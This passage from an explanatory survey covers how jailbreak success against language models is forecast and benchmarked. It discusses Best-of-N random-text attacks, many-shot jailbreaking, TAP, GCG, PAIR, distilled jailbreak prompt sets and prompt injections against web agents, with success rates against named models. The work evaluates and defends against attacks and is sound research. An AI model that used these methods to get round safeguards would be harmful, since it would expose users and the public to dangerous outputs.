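They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. When predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, the method had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. For example, when random text changes were used against GPT-4.1 mini, the actual ASR@1000 according to one judge was 92.6%. The method predicted 89.4%, and the obvious approach predicted 77.2%. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the method's average error was still only 2.9 points.

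Other ways of fitting the curve are less reliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual method of drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the success rates. The points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The trend at small budgets may also differ from the one at large budgets. In their tests, the line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also fit a Beta distribution, but they always use the next attempt on a behaviour with the fewest successes so far, because knowing whether an easy behaviour has a $p$ of 25% or 75% helps very little in predicting success rates at large budgets.

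The shape of the curve is still in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that it does not follow a fixed power law. He attacked small open models with random noise, mostly added to their internal representation of the prompt, and used 100 noisy versions of each prompt to predict the result of 10,000. On one Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. If the exponent keeps rising, a fixed power law would underestimate attack success, which is consistent with the low forecasts Hughes and colleagues got for the weaker models.

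Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. On two Qwen models, its forecasts of the share of prompts still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, while forecasts from a Beta distribution were off by 1.7 to 2. These were single studies on small models, so it is too early to say which curve is best for the most widely used models.

A finite benchmark also limits extrapolation. After enough attempts, only the hardest prompt remains unbroken, and the curve then describes that prompt rather than the model in general. For one of the Qwen models, this happened after roughly 100 attempts under a lenient judge.

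That judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, but a human check found that only 14% of the flagged responses were harmful, so an accurate forecast of its verdicts mostly predicts false positives. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses, and 79% of those were harmful. Biroli's method predicted this stricter classifier's results equally well, but low forecasting error doesn't show that either curve measures real harm.

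### The riskiest prompt among many

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of a million different prompts will be, having tested only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that appears to fail may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so it contains useful information even if nobody sees it succeed. The method has four steps:

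1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every prompt in the test.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are in the test.
4. Extend the line to find the score of a one-in-a-million prompt, or whatever rarity matches the expected use, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. The line implies that $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\log p$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its previous value. Repeating that reduction gives a probability of 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000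 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely each question was to elicit one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate that probability without sampling many responses. For two Claude models and the corresponding base models, they used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

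A smaller test, closer to a real jailbreak, counted any response from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key term for making the substance. The method's average error was about 17 percentage points, and in three quarters of cases it correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. That is accurate enough to help decide where to test further, but not to certify that a model is safe.

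The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they had no way to check this.

### Forecasts for one attack

All these methods assume that future attempts resemble the ones in the test. In the earlier notation, they estimate $p(x,a)$ for one attack $a$, or for prompts from one source, and then extrapolate to more attempts. The worst-case rate $R(A)$ depends on the best attack available for each behaviour, and repeating one attack gives no information about the others.

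In the Best-of-N experiments on GPT-4o, randomly altered requests (with a few letters scrambled, for example) succeeded 22 times as often as the plain request when each was given 500 attempts. A tester who repeated only the plain request could have predicted its success rate perfectly and still missed nearly all the risk from the altered ones.

Hughes and colleagues also combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this reduced the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests from about 6,000 to 274. A developer who had used the original curve to limit attempts per account would have set the limit about 20 times too high. Feng and colleagues likewise describe their fitted values as properties of a particular dataset, attacker, target and judge.

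Attackers who learn from replies also violate the independence assumption, because each reply can change the next attempt's chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks such as PAIR from their method, and Biroli says the same of PAIR and GCG. A tester could instead treat a complete search as one attempt and repeat it from scratch. The formula would then apply, provided no search learned from another, but the forecast would cover only that search method.

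The forecasts are also least useful when a static score is zero. If every attempt at every behaviour fails, the results give no way to estimate how $p$ varies. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues' standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and nobody could have predicted from repeating it that the version they rewrote for that model would succeed.

### Do static scores rank models correctly?

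Static scores may be unreliable for comparing models as well as for estimating absolute risk, because the ranking can change as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any behaviour, while another always fails on 5% of behaviours and never on the rest. The first looks five times safer on a single attempt, but by the sixth it will probably have failed on more behaviours than the second. Feng and colleagues observed a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. Random text changes succeeded less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes, but overtook it by the fifteenth.

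A safety benchmark's ranking of models might also reflect their general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by combining models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a capability score and measuring how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to do better on the safety benchmark.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
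|---|---|
| ANLI (questions written to fool older language models) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE (language tests with typos and rewording) | 65.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| TAP jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard to classify) | 97.9% |
| Gradient attack on ordinary photographs | −41.8% |

AdvGLUE's correlation with capability is about the same as the 61.7% for the unaltered questions, so adding typos and rewording the questions did little to make it measure robustness separately from capability. A developer could probably improve its AdvGLUE score just by training a more capable model. The jailbreak scores don't have this problem, because more capable models did slightly worse on them.

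*Safetywashing* describes the difference as one between static and dynamic tests. That fits the two image tests, which run a gradient attack against each model. But all three jailbreak sets are static in the sense used here, because *Safetywashing* replayed prompts that HarmBench had generated earlier. The low correlations show that jailbreak prompts measure something other than general ability, but not that they rank models as an adaptive attacker would.

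Chen and colleagues' results for seven web agents give some direct evidence on whether static tests rank models in the same order as adaptive attacks. In 12 of the 21 possible pairs, the same agent was safer under both the original and the adapted injections. The order reversed in 7 pairs, and the other 2 were tied under the original injections. Random ordering would get about half the pairs right, so the static ranking was only slightly better than chance. One reason is that the original injections rarely succeeded on any agent, so the agents' scores differed little. Some models also swapped order between Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests, though the two tests may cover different behaviours.

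Ranking models by small differences is common in benchmarking generally. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish reliably. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A static ranking is more trustworthy when the differences are large and the attacks succeed reasonably often.

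### Turning new attacks into new prompt sets

One way to keep a static benchmark useful is to rebuild it from newer attacks. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate this:

1. Start with a list of harmful requests, in this case 200 from HarmBench.
2. Run several published attacks, including TAP, on four small open models, and save the prompts they produce.
3. Send every saved prompt to all four models.
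4. Keep the prompts that break the most models, and use them to test other models.

The final 500 prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against models that played no part in building the set, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts. A random selection from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing prompts that worked on several models. This selection reduces the problem of prompts that work only on the model used to find them.

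The strongest selection covered only 77.5% of the original requests. A more balanced version covered all of them and still succeeded 80.3% of the time. Selecting prompts that break more models also makes it harder to tell the models apart, because a prompt that breaks almost every model gives little information about which is safer. The strongest selection produced non-overlapping confidence intervals for 71.1% of model pairs, slightly fewer than the 75.6% for the plain HarmBench prompts.

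Testers can rerun the process when developers have trained on the old prompts or when researchers publish better attacks. The rankings seem fairly stable across these reruns. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without any of the original prompts, and the new version ranked only 4 of the 45 pairs among ten models differently. Across all the changes they tried, the average rank correlation was 0.893, where 1 means identical rankings. But these static tests share most of their method, so their agreement doesn't show that either ranking would hold under an adaptive attack.

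One result suggests that a low static score might not hold when an attacker makes more attempts. A version of Llama 3 8B protected by Circuit Breakers had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models tested on the static set, at 7.0%. (The paper also says that every model it tested this way exceeded 60%, which can't be true of this one.) Best-of-N broke the same protected model on 52% of requests. The two tests used different judges and requests, but the differences aren't large enough to make 7% a good estimate of how often an attacker could succeed.

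Choosing prompts that work on many models probably makes this problem worse. The method favours weaknesses that models share and discards prompts that exploit a weakness found in only one model, although an adaptive attacker would look for such weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues did not run new attacks against each tested model for comparison, so we don't know how much of the risk from adaptive attacks their prompts capture. They say that their method doesn't replace red-teaming, in which people or programs look for new failures.

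### Private tests built from competitions

Human attackers can supply newer strategies than published algorithms can. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gets its attacks from public competitions in which participants try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. Gray Swan, which also makes the defended model Cygnet, has run 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than \$1 million in prizes. It keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

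Its tests for chemical and biological misuse use both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and cover 54 models. Each score is the chance of a break within one attempt. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores are better evidence than equally low scores on AdvBench would be, because people developed the attacks while watching how recent models responded, and developers have no published list to train on. Frequent competitions also let Gray Swan add new tricks soon after someone discovers them.

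However, participants adapted their attacks during the competition. If Gray Swan collected an attack before a model's release, the participant who wrote it was probably working on another model and couldn't have exploited the new one's particular weaknesses. Hiding the models' names makes the competition fairer but also removes knowledge that a real attacker would have. Because the items are private, outsiders can't check how closely they resemble attacks that a developer has already seen.

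The competitions measure adaptive attacks more directly, but a break rate per message can't show how likely a skilled attacker is to succeed by the end of a day's work. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Real attempts vary far more in their chance of success. In Gray Swan's figures for 26 models, 1,179 of 4,508 participants produced all 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. Gray Swan also counts each user message as an attempt, so a long conversation that ends in a break adds many failures to the total.
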